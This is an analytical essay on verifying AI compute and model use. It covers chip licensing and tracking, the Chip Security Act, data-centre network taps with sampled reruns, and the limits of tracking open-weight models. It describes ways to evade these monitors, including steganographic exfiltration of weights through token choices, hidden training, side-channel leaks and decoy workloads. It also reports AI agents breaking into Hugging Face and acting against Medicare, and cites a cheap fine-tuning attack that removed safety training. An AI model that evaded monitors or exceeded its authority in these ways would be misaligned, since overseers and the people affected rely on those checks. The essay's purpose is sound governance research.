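**Usage licences** would make a chip work only with a valid permit. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted regulators to write rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A permit could also allow a fixed number of operations, after which the owner would have to ask for another. A regulator would then learn roughly how much computing the chip had done, but not whether it was used to answer questions about deposits or to train a new model.

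With **flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** (FlexHEG), each AI chip would come with a second, secure processor that monitors it, and both would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The parties to an agreement could load rules onto the secure processor and change them later, for instance to allow only approved models or to require a signed log entry for every reply. Of the four approaches, only FlexHEG could in theory enforce complete logging against the chip owner's wishes. But manufacturers and rival governments would have to trust the same new hardware, and designing and installing it would probably take years.

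### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking

The US Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some safeguard against smuggling, and would make manufacturers share credible information about diverted chips with the government. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

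The Chip Security Act does not specifically require tracking by the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies and timed signals as the options. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which could give owners time to move smuggled chips. The objection is sound, although the department could presumably still order surprise visits.

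The bill gives less support to usage licences. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft forbade any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and left telemetry and performance limits to a later study.

By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

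In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that they could meet the requirements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

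Nvidia then largely settled the technical question itself. It had already begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, it announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software. It also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

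China had already objected to tracking in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. A timed location check needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the distinction mattered little to Nvidia, because it could lose foreign customers over either suspicion. The suspicion is hard to disprove while only the manufacturer can inspect the chip's design and firmware.

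Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip, because a company can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide.

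## Verifying everything a data centre runs

A check on a single reply needs a reply that somebody outside the company has received. Suppose a company runs 100,000 GPUs under an international agreement to serve only one approved model. It could attach a valid proof to every answer about deposits while using 10,000 of those GPUs to train a more powerful successor. The letting agent would still get the model she paid for. A rival government that had stopped its own training in return would have a serious complaint, but it could not detect the training by examining replies.

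To close this gap, inspectors need a record of everything that enters and leaves the building, and the operator must not be able to edit that record or switch off the equipment that makes it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this might work with existing chips.

### Counting the chips and closing the exits

Inspectors first need a list of the chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China move almost all their AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and governments would find the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures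 Nvidia's chips. Nobody has tried this, and the measures below do not cover chips missing from the list.

Inspectors then have to make sure that data can leave only through known cables. They monitor who enters the building, check the wiring and install sensors for radio signals and sound. They also place a network tap, a device that copies the passing traffic, on each permitted cable.

Baker and colleagues list several places for taps, from the connections of a single chip to the links between groups of servers. Cankaya explains in *Research Note* that a tap on the links between server racks doesn't capture what the servers inside one rack send each other. Taps closer to the chips capture more but have to handle far more data.

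Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put their taps at the outermost position, between the whole data centre and the outside world. The taps would detect an attempt to send out the results of the secret training, but not the training itself. This limits the method, because the company could keep the new model in the building until its government quit the agreement.

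### Recording traffic without reading it

The letting agent's question reaches the data centre encrypted. A gateway decrypts it, and the tap sits between the gateway and the servers. The tap hashes the contents of the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes.

It also removes patterns in the timing of data packets and overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as the arbitrary number that starts a connection. The new numbers have to be random, or attackers could predict them and hijack connections. Since neither side trusts the other to choose them, both contribute to every number through a coin-flip protocol.

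The operator needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, divides the light on the tap's outgoing cable. Half goes to the inspectors and half to the operator, who calculates hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match. Both sides can examine the splitter, so they don't have to agree on a trustworthy chip. This is a big advantage because, according to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

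The operator keeps the full traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that cover each exchange, such as the reply to the letting agent. A host that keeps its own log can leave a request out, but here the inspectors already hold hashes of the request, so a missing record is as suspicious as a false one.

Keeping the traffic takes much more storage than keeping an ordinary log. Chat services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a 500-token reply grows from 2 to about 100 kilobytes. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 GPUs handle about 17 billion requests a day. At 500 tokens per reply, the operator would have to store about 1.7 petabytes a day. Sending several tokens at once would reduce the total, and networking software that always produces identical packets would let the operator regenerate the traffic instead of storing it.

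### Rerunning a sample

Inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching traffic. As with spot checks on a host's replies, the number of hashes they need to check doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

The checks take place in an isolated room inside the operator's building. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reassembles the question and reply, and reruns the model with the recorded batch sizes and software versions. The clusters then compare their findings. If they agree, a short result leaves the room through another cable with a splitter. If the clusters found no problems, the result may contain only the hashes that passed.

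The GPUs that rerun the model are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Cankaya therefore has a much simpler device send them the question and settings but withhold the operator's claimed reply, so that a compromised GPU can't fake a match to it.

In the discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a reader objected that recomputation seems to require sharing the weights with an adversary. In Cankaya's design, the weights enter a room that contains the adversary's equipment but never leave it. Keeping them secret then depends on the room, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A faulty verdict can also carry information, since an inspectors' computer could be programmed to report a false mismatch to send a 1. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

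Zero-knowledge proofs could make the room unnecessary. Cankaya calculates that at zkLLM's 2024 speed, 100 of the 200,000 GPUs could generate proofs for about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But either the proofs would have to reproduce the GPUs' rounding exactly, which nobody has done at this scale, or the operator would have to serve a model converted to whole numbers.

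### What could still get out

If inspectors accept either word when a model rates two almost equally, a 500-token reply can hide about 10 bits. A large data centre producing 17 billion replies a day could therefore hide 21 gigabytes daily. That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about seven weeks, or the text of about ten million secret replies every day. Exact replay would prevent this.

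The taps don't stop customers from hiding messages in their questions, because people can write whatever they like. A secret user could therefore send in instructions for forbidden work, although getting the results back would be harder.

Data can also leak through radio waves and power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep these leaks below a few kilobits per second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But the same leak could carry about 5,000 ordinary replies in a day, which might be enough to pass on the main findings of a secret research project.

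### Memory, power and one-way links

Other measures could make undeclared work harder to hide inside the building or limit what it can send out.

| Measure | What it detects or prevents | What it leaks | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory challenges | Undeclared data in a machine's memory | Little, if the test data is random | First experiments |
| Power and cooling sensors | Whether chips are running, and perhaps what kind of work they do | How busy the site is, and when | Early research and a small demonstration |
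| Caps on internal bandwidth | Training spread over many servers | The limit itself, which both sides know | Published analysis |
| One-way links | Data flowing back through the same cable | Nothing by themselves | Proven components, but no reported prototype of a full data centre |

In a **memory challenge**, a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen places. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that keeps a secret model in a tenth of its memory has no room for a tenth of that data. Checking fifty places would have a 99.5% chance of finding missing data. The machine could fetch it from elsewhere, but that would be slower. Reading its own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while a request to another server takes one or two microseconds and even a very fast solid-state disk takes about three. Cankaya says nobody has yet demonstrated,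 over a network, that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Filling the memory also interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that it takes tens of minutes to fill the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips, and hours to fill their disks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained version disappears before anyone can copy it to the servers that would use it. Unless wiping becomes much faster, the data centre would have no time left to serve customers.

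Inspectors could instead check that the memory holds the approved model, which can stay there while the service runs. Baker and colleagues suggest using taps to check that most of a cluster's memory contains known data such as weights. Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes, would fill 87% of the memory of eight H100s. The remaining 13% has to hold customers' conversations as the model processes them, and its contents change too quickly for a simple comparison. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for proofs of memory or work to account for more than 95% of computation, so that developers could secretly use at most 5%.

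**Power and cooling sensors** are easier to install. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* says that inspectors can tell from a huge data centre's power and cooling use whether its GPUs are off. If the company claims that 10,000 GPUs are idle but the building uses as much power as before, inspectors have good reason to question the claim. But power readings can't identify the model that wrote a reply. Researchers at *AViD Workshop 2026* described early work on recognising broad types of work from the power signatures of AI chips. They thought the coarseness of the readings might be an advantage between rival states, because coarse readings expose fewer commercial secrets.

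In a demonstration that Cankaya cites, Hausenloy and Li had Claude read a machine's power use, memory use, clock speeds and temperature, and judge whether it was training or serving a model. To mislead such an inspector, a company could run useless calculations to make one kind of work look like another.

**Caps on internal bandwidth** rely on a difference between training and serving. Chips training one model together must constantly exchange large updates, while separate groups of chips can serve different customers with little communication between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin examine whether slow links between groups could prevent large-scale training in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). They call their analysis a starting point for future work.

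**One-way links**, or data diodes, can be as simple as a laser at one end of a fibre and a light detector at the other. Cankaya uses one to bring the inspectors' requests into the isolated room without letting anything back out the same way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing whole data centres into separate zones with such links, to protect models from the most advanced state attackers. RAND says operators could build them with today's technology, but the limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them suitable mainly for national security and emergency services. RAND's goal is to keep secrets in, and inspectors would still have to monitor what the permitted links carry.

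### What people have built

Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt, and about 100 American service providers have probes for court-ordered wiretaps, but none of these systems has to satisfy two hostile governments at once.

The complete device that Cankaya and colleagues propose exists only as a specification. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Researchers at Rice University have used a reprogrammed network switch to build something close to the part that removes hidden messages from packets. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need simpler, purpose-made circuits that are harder to tamper with.

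Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, combining taps with the replay method of Karvonen and colleagues. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures, so the results should be more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

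RAND's work is at an earlier stage. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, its researchers discussed secure logging for later recomputation and using memory challenges to show what a data centre is doing. RAND was still hiring people to develop prototypes.

Much of the engineering still has to be done. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, summarises a status report by Amodo on the 17 strands of work its approach needs. Only four were active, and the prospects for memory wipes were uncertain. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology is one to two years away, which looks optimistic for something that has to withstand attack by a major power.

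AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is less confident about what people can see, because an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Interviews are probably most useful for detecting a large training project, which many employees would know about. They would help much less if two engineers replaced the approved model on a few servers.

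### The price in secrets

The most ambitious proposals depend on the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by both countries. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep access to current applications. Verification is central to the proposed agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

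The two governments have set themselves much smaller tasks so far. Their summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for official talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes these talks as vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the countries share information about emerging threats and ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, which would not require either side to let inspectors into a data centre.

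On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors, including Chinese and Western scholars (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the countries could develop verification tools that both trust. It doesn't commit either government to anything, and it says that practical arrangements need more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. However, it gives researchers from both countries a common list of options to debate.

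Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks explains why agreement may remain difficult even if the equipment works. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

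Daley expects the same conflict over AI, where solving one problem would make another worse. To find out whether a company has exceeded a training limit, inspectors might ask what chips it has, how they are connected and how much it uses them. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and which sites do military work. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an AI system combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A country would have to consider what its rival could learn from the same data years later. If it released less, the remaining doubt would help domestic opponents who wanted stricter inspections.

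The best reply is that sampling can provide more assurance without releasing more detail. If inspectors check 300 records a day and all of them pass, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of records are false. If they check 3,000 and all of them pass, that limit falls to 0.1%, and the only extra information they receive is 2,700 more passes. The splitters also largely provide what Daley calls filterability, the inspected country's ability to separate evidence of compliance from its secrets and check what inspectors have collected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that investing in verification now can widen the range of agreements that are politically possible later.

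This reply works for routine checks if the isolated room is secure, but no test has shown that it is secure against a major power's intelligence services. It works less well for the list of chips, which is itself sensitive. The number of hashes could also reveal how busy a data centre is, unless the operator adds dummy traffic. And when a record fails for no obvious reason, inspectors will want to see more than a verdict, which brings back Daley's conflict. The two sides would therefore have to negotiate the rules for investigating failures before the first one occurs.

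A country that expects a lasting lead may not want an agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend both developing verification technology and extending America's lead over China. They argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Chinese officials could reasonably read these recommendations as a plan to negotiate later, on worse terms for them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as its relative power changes.

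### Claims that inspectors could and could not check

A regime with all these parts could support a claim such as "apart from at most 0.1% of the recorded work, these chips ran only this approved model". The percentage comes from the number of samples. The claim covers only recorded work because outer taps don't capture work that stays inside the building. To extend the claim to that work, inspectors would need memory challenges or taps much closer to the chips. They would need the same additions to support a claim that the chips served models without training any.

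Inspectors could still check simpler claims with weaker evidence. Power sensors might be enough to confirm that a site was switched off. Amodo suggests verifying that a company trains a model only with agreed code and data. Training is harder to check than serving, because each step depends on the one before and the chips exchange enormous amounts of data.

Inspectors could not reliably tell what a reply was for. A game studio and a team building a forbidden model might both ask for help speeding up a matrix program, and the same reply would serve both. Cankaya proposes having AI systems in the isolated room look for banned uses. Readers of the draft objected that these systems would produce too many false alarms. If such a system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, 3,000 samples a day yield about three false alarms. An operator that used 0.1% of its capacity for banned work would add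 at most about three correct ones, and could dismiss all six as errors.

A faithful record also doesn't mean that the model behaved well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their models generated the attack commands, so an inspector who reran those steps would have found that the outputs matched the record exactly.

The system doesn't cover undeclared chips. Cankaya accepts a reader's objection that the design fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the inspectors don't know about, and considers this more a political problem than a technical one.

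## What tracking open models would require

If the letting agent downloads an open model and runs it on her laptop, nobody else has a record of her question or the reply. Some people conclude that reliable tracking of open models is impossible without intrusive monitoring. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can copy published weights, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. Whoever runs a copy controls the decoding and the logs.
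3. Fine-tuning can erase a mark built into the weights.
4. A reliable record therefore has to come from outside the model, through rules that bind the people who run it or the machines they use.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another, so no single site could withdraw it.

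A 2024 report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, says that developers who publish weights give up "control over and visibility into" what users do. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues extend the point to agents. A user can run a downloaded agent at home or build one from parts made by several companies, and a malicious user might do so to stay hidden from regulators. Gloaguen and colleagues found no watermark that survived all the common changes to a model, and newer ones also weaken.

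None of these works calls tracking impossible. NTIA says that running models locally "limits" monitoring, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls monitoring "more difficult". The stronger claim appears in arguments against regulation. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published by From the New World, warns that restricting software or published models would require "total surveillance" of engineers and researchers, and favors limits on hardware instead.

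Advocates of a treaty also turn to hardware, but they want to stop dangerous models before anyone can publish them. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that an agreement to slow AI development would need verification, for example through chip tracking, on-chip mechanisms and an international chip registry. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify. One reason to focus on hardware, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that large training runs are detectable. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, so rules that can stop someone from training a new open model may do nothing to track the outputs of an existing one.

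The argument's weak point is its last step, which assumes that a record must cover everyone, including people who want to hide. It also matters who runs the model. A company that sells an open model's replies has an address, staff and a bank account, and a regulator can order it to keep logs. The number of users who rely on such companies depends partly on how much memory the model needs to run.

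### What fits on a laptop

A computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights:

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

| Parameters | Example | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | Roughly the size of Kimi K2 | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |

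The conversation and the serving program need some memory too. At 4 bits, the smallest model runs on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes, and the middle one on a laptop with 32 gigabytes or a good gaming graphics card. The largest needs at least seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and in practice a server with eight. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of $40,000 per H100, so those eight chips would cost $320,000.

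A cheaper way to run the largest model is on a server without AI chips, which can have 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for the 4-bit version. To write a token, the server has to read every weight that the token uses. If a mixture-of-experts model uses 32 billion weights per token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the memory delivers 200 gigabytes per second, the server can write at most about 12 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, although the owner would wait much longer for the model to process a long document. One patient person could therefore use a very large open model without owning any of the chips that treaties would regulate, but a business could not serve thousands of customers this way.

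Rules for cloud companies and data centres could therefore reach nearly all businesses that serve the largest models, but they could reach the two smaller models only when people run them on someone else's machines.

This boundary moves as smaller models improve. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only a factor of two. Much of the rest probably came from smaller or more efficient models and better software. But price is an imperfect guide to model size, because a mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory.

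The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. That comparison includes open models of any size, so it doesn't show how long it takes for the same abilities to appear in models that can run on a laptop. Gomes points to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which included smaller models that came with compressed versions and instructions for running them locally.

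Good figures on where people run open models are scarce. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed models on consumer machines with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Neither fact shows how much people use these models. One download may serve a hobbyist for an evening or a company with a million customers, and Hugging Face can't count copies that users pass on. NTIA expects large or heavily used models to be more likely to run in commercial data centres, which is consistent with how much memory large models need, but it gives no percentage.

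### Where someone could keep the record

A government that wanted records of open models could impose them in six places.

| Place | Use it could reach | What it would have to observe | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Most large-scale use of the biggest models, and smaller jobs on rented machines | Customers' identities and computing use, plus the text if someone is to trace it | Cloud companies and their customers |
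| AI chips | The same, plus private data centres that have suitable chips | The software loaded and the work done | Chip makers and buyers |
| Personal devices | In principle, all local use | Every program that might be running a model | Everyone who owns a computer |
| Internet providers | Downloads and remote use | Where traffic goes and how much there is | Every subscriber |
| Services that agents contact | Agents' actions, wherever the model runs | Requests and the identifiers attached to them | The services and all their users |
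| Platforms for content | Public posts | Everything people post | Everyone who posts |

Cloud companies either sell a model's replies or rent out machines. Those that sell replies can log, sign and watermark them, as Anthropic can with Claude. Those that rent out machines know who pays and how heavily the GPUs are used, but usually not what the model writes. Chan and colleagues suggest that the rental companies look for large deployments and ask the customers running them to prove that they keep records of their agents. Small customers would be exempt.

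Governments could organise this monitoring fairly easily, because the machines are concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites a 2024 count of 101 cloud regions with GPUs, spread across 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of those regions. But a few companies dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues warn that watching all their customers would amount to "monitoring much of society". The US government proposed rules requiring cloud companies to report certain AI work by foreign customers, but the rules never took effect.

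Chips that attest to the software they run could extend the record to privately owned data centres. Gomes favours this approach because developers could still publish their weights widely while attestation recorded how people used them. His scheme would also limit how much computing a chip does for software it can't attest to. Buyers would face more paperwork, though according to Fudan University, US guidance already expects exporters and users of controlled chips to document the customer's business history, source of funds and ultimate owner.

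Extending such features to consumer machines would take years. If people keep their laptops for six years and every new one has the feature, half of all laptops will still lack it after three years, and anyone who wanted to avoid it would keep an old one.

Software on personal devices could act sooner, but models would be hard to detect. The software could search the disk for files whose hashes match known weights, but any change to the model, such as quantizing it, would change the hashes. It would therefore have to recognise the computation itself, which consists largely of the same matrix multiplications that computers use to draw games and edit video. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion computers each year, a million innocent owners would have to explain what they had been running. To trace the tenant's email, it would also have to store what the model wrote, or at least a hash. The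 owner could delete the software or install another operating system unless the manufacturer locked the machine.

Harack and colleagues think verification in data centres is workable, but they say that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, "faces severe political challenges". Laptops are less secret than weapons, but there are far more of them and they hold people's private information.

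Internet providers can see very little of this use. At 100 megabits per second, the 4-gigabyte model downloads in just over five minutes. Encryption hides which file it is, so the traffic could easily be a film. People can also share the file on a memory stick. Once the model is on a laptop, it runs without using the network. Network taps can work at a data centre because inspectors know all the network exits, and every exchange with the model has to pass through one of them.

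Tracking is more promising at the services that an AI agent contacts, because they can record what it does even when it runs on a laptop. Suppose the letting agent's local model returns a deposit by bank transfer. The bank sees the transfer whatever software requested it, and could refuse requests from AI agents that lack a trusted identifier. Chan and colleagues recognise that an AI agent could get around this by using the bank's website as a person would, and could even forge identity documents. The bank might then demand proof of identity from everyone, which would also burden human customers.

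Chan and colleagues also worry that people would have to use agents from a few approved companies, which might log far more than necessary. They suggest free identifier software for people who run their own agents, with independent bodies certifying the identifiers. This would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Governments could require identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or only from businesses above a certain size. If something goes wrong, courts could also be more lenient with users who had adopted identifiers. Such rules would create records of many of the actions that matter most without anyone reading private drafts.

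Platforms that host public content already know which account published a post, and in cases of fraud or harassment the account is usually more useful than the name of the model. Platforms can also check for marks or run a style detector, but these add weak evidence about the model, and honest writers will sometimes face false accusations. Platforms can't see a letter printed at home or an encrypted message.

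### Proof on request

Open weights make it easier for people to prove where a text came from if they want to. The letting agent could hand over the model's name and hash, her full input, the settings, the seed and the unedited reply. Anyone with suitable hardware could then repeat the run, allowing for small rounding differences, without trusting a host or a chip manufacturer.

The proof needs every one of these items. The weights must be the published ones, because she could fine-tune her own copy to write anything. She must also reveal the input, because otherwise she might have told the model to repeat a text she had written herself.

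She could also try many seeds until the model wrote what she wanted. If a reply has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, about one seed in 1,024 produces it, and a laptop could find one quickly. For 200 such tokens, the chance is one in $2^{200}$, so no search would succeed. A match on a long text is therefore very good evidence that the model produced the wording from that input. But she might still have asked twenty times and kept the reply that suited her. Someone else could prevent this by choosing the seed in advance.

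Nobody can force a person who runs an open model on her own laptop to prove that it wrote an email. If she says she wrote the email herself, an investigator has no input or seed with which to rerun the model. He could calculate how probable the text is under popular open models, but she may have used a fine-tuned copy or edited the output. A court could order her to hand over the laptop, and he might find a model on it, but the program may not have saved any conversations.

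Someone who really did write the email herself is in the same position, because there is no run to replay. States that sign a treaty can agree to treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating. If a government treated individuals without a record the same way, it would punish people who wrote their own emails.

Loke and Casper (2026) point out in The Wire China that open weights also let researchers anywhere inspect and test a model, so neither the United States nor China would have to trust the other's word about it. They propose a joint technical group that could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models. Such testing is a good way to check what a model can do, but it doesn't reveal what people do with it. Loke and Casper say that the weights spread through "often unmonitorable channels".

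### How well are closed models tracked?

Tracking closed models also has gaps. Some hosts keep no logs for certain customers, paraphrasing often removes watermarks, and OpenAI took weeks to find and report what its own agent had done to Medicare. A host's logs are also of little use to people who can't see them. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The hosts may have records of those conversations that the employers lack.

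Keeping the weights secret doesn't guarantee control of the model's behaviour either. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes describes, Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, at a cost of less than $0.20.

The main difference is that a host can still change how it runs and tracks its model after release. If it keeps no logs today, it can start tomorrow, and a court can order it to. The host can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. A developer who releases a model openly gives up the option of tracking it later, which has value even if a host isn't using it yet.

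Gomes replies that restrictions can weaken oversight by driving people to foreign hosts, smuggled chips and informal copies. He expects less of this if governments offer a monitored alternative, such as subsidised cloud access. The idea is plausible, but his evidence is indirect. He cites the office workers in the Gartner survey and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs. Neither case shows what people do when they lose access to new open models.

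Gloria Z calls the choice between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy", because a host could prove that it applies safety rules without reading anyone's chats. This works for hosts that want to attract customers. The letting agent already has privacy on her laptop and gains nothing from proving what software it runs, so an outsider would have to force her.

### Chip rules without watching people

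In a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, against the charge that it would create a global surveillance state. He writes that the plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Companies would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

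Alexander compares this with the rules for medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which burden factories and pharmacies but not most people. He expects AI chips to become a few percent more expensive. The rules would not cover phones and laptops because they are so bad at training large models. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. The largest successful training run spread across different locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

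Some readers of Astral Codex Ten were unconvinced. One had built a home computer from cheap old server parts and feared that the rules would cover today's best chips once they are old and affordable. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit. These would become the cheapest way to train AI, so regulators would widen the rules until they covered almost every computer. Several doubted that anyone can make a chip that draws graphics well but can't run AI, since both tasks use the same kind of math.

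Other readers answered that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time, and that AI chips are specialised enough to tell apart. For now, that seems right about training. But under Plan A, governments might have to limit sales of consumer hardware through tradable permits, or redesign the chips, if the total amount of that hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level. Alexander estimates that this would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

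His defence succeeds partly because Plan A doesn't try to track open models that already exist. It would forbid companies in the United States and China to train new ones after 2030, and leave existing copies alone. The comparison with medicines is also limited, because Plan A contains no register of who uses which model. Pharmacies, as Alexander mentions, enter every sale of a controlled medicine into a database that doctors can search.

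If a government wanted to record what people do with published models, the readers' objections would be much stronger. A laptop can't train a frontier model, but it can run a model with 8 billion parameters. Alexander relies on the wide gap between AI chips and consumer chips, which mostly disappears when people are running models rather than training them.

### All use, most use or the largest models

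Recording all use of open models would require intrusive monitoring, and even that would probably miss some use. If every new computer came locked and monitored, someone with an old one could still run a model in private.

The claim is much weaker for most use, because hosts could log the replies they sell, and ordinary business rules could require them to. If hosts produce 90% of the text from open models, such rules would cover that 90%, but nobody can say with confidence whether the real share is higher or lower. One could reasonably object that a host's logs are intrusive in themselves, but that objection applies equally to Claude and ChatGPT.

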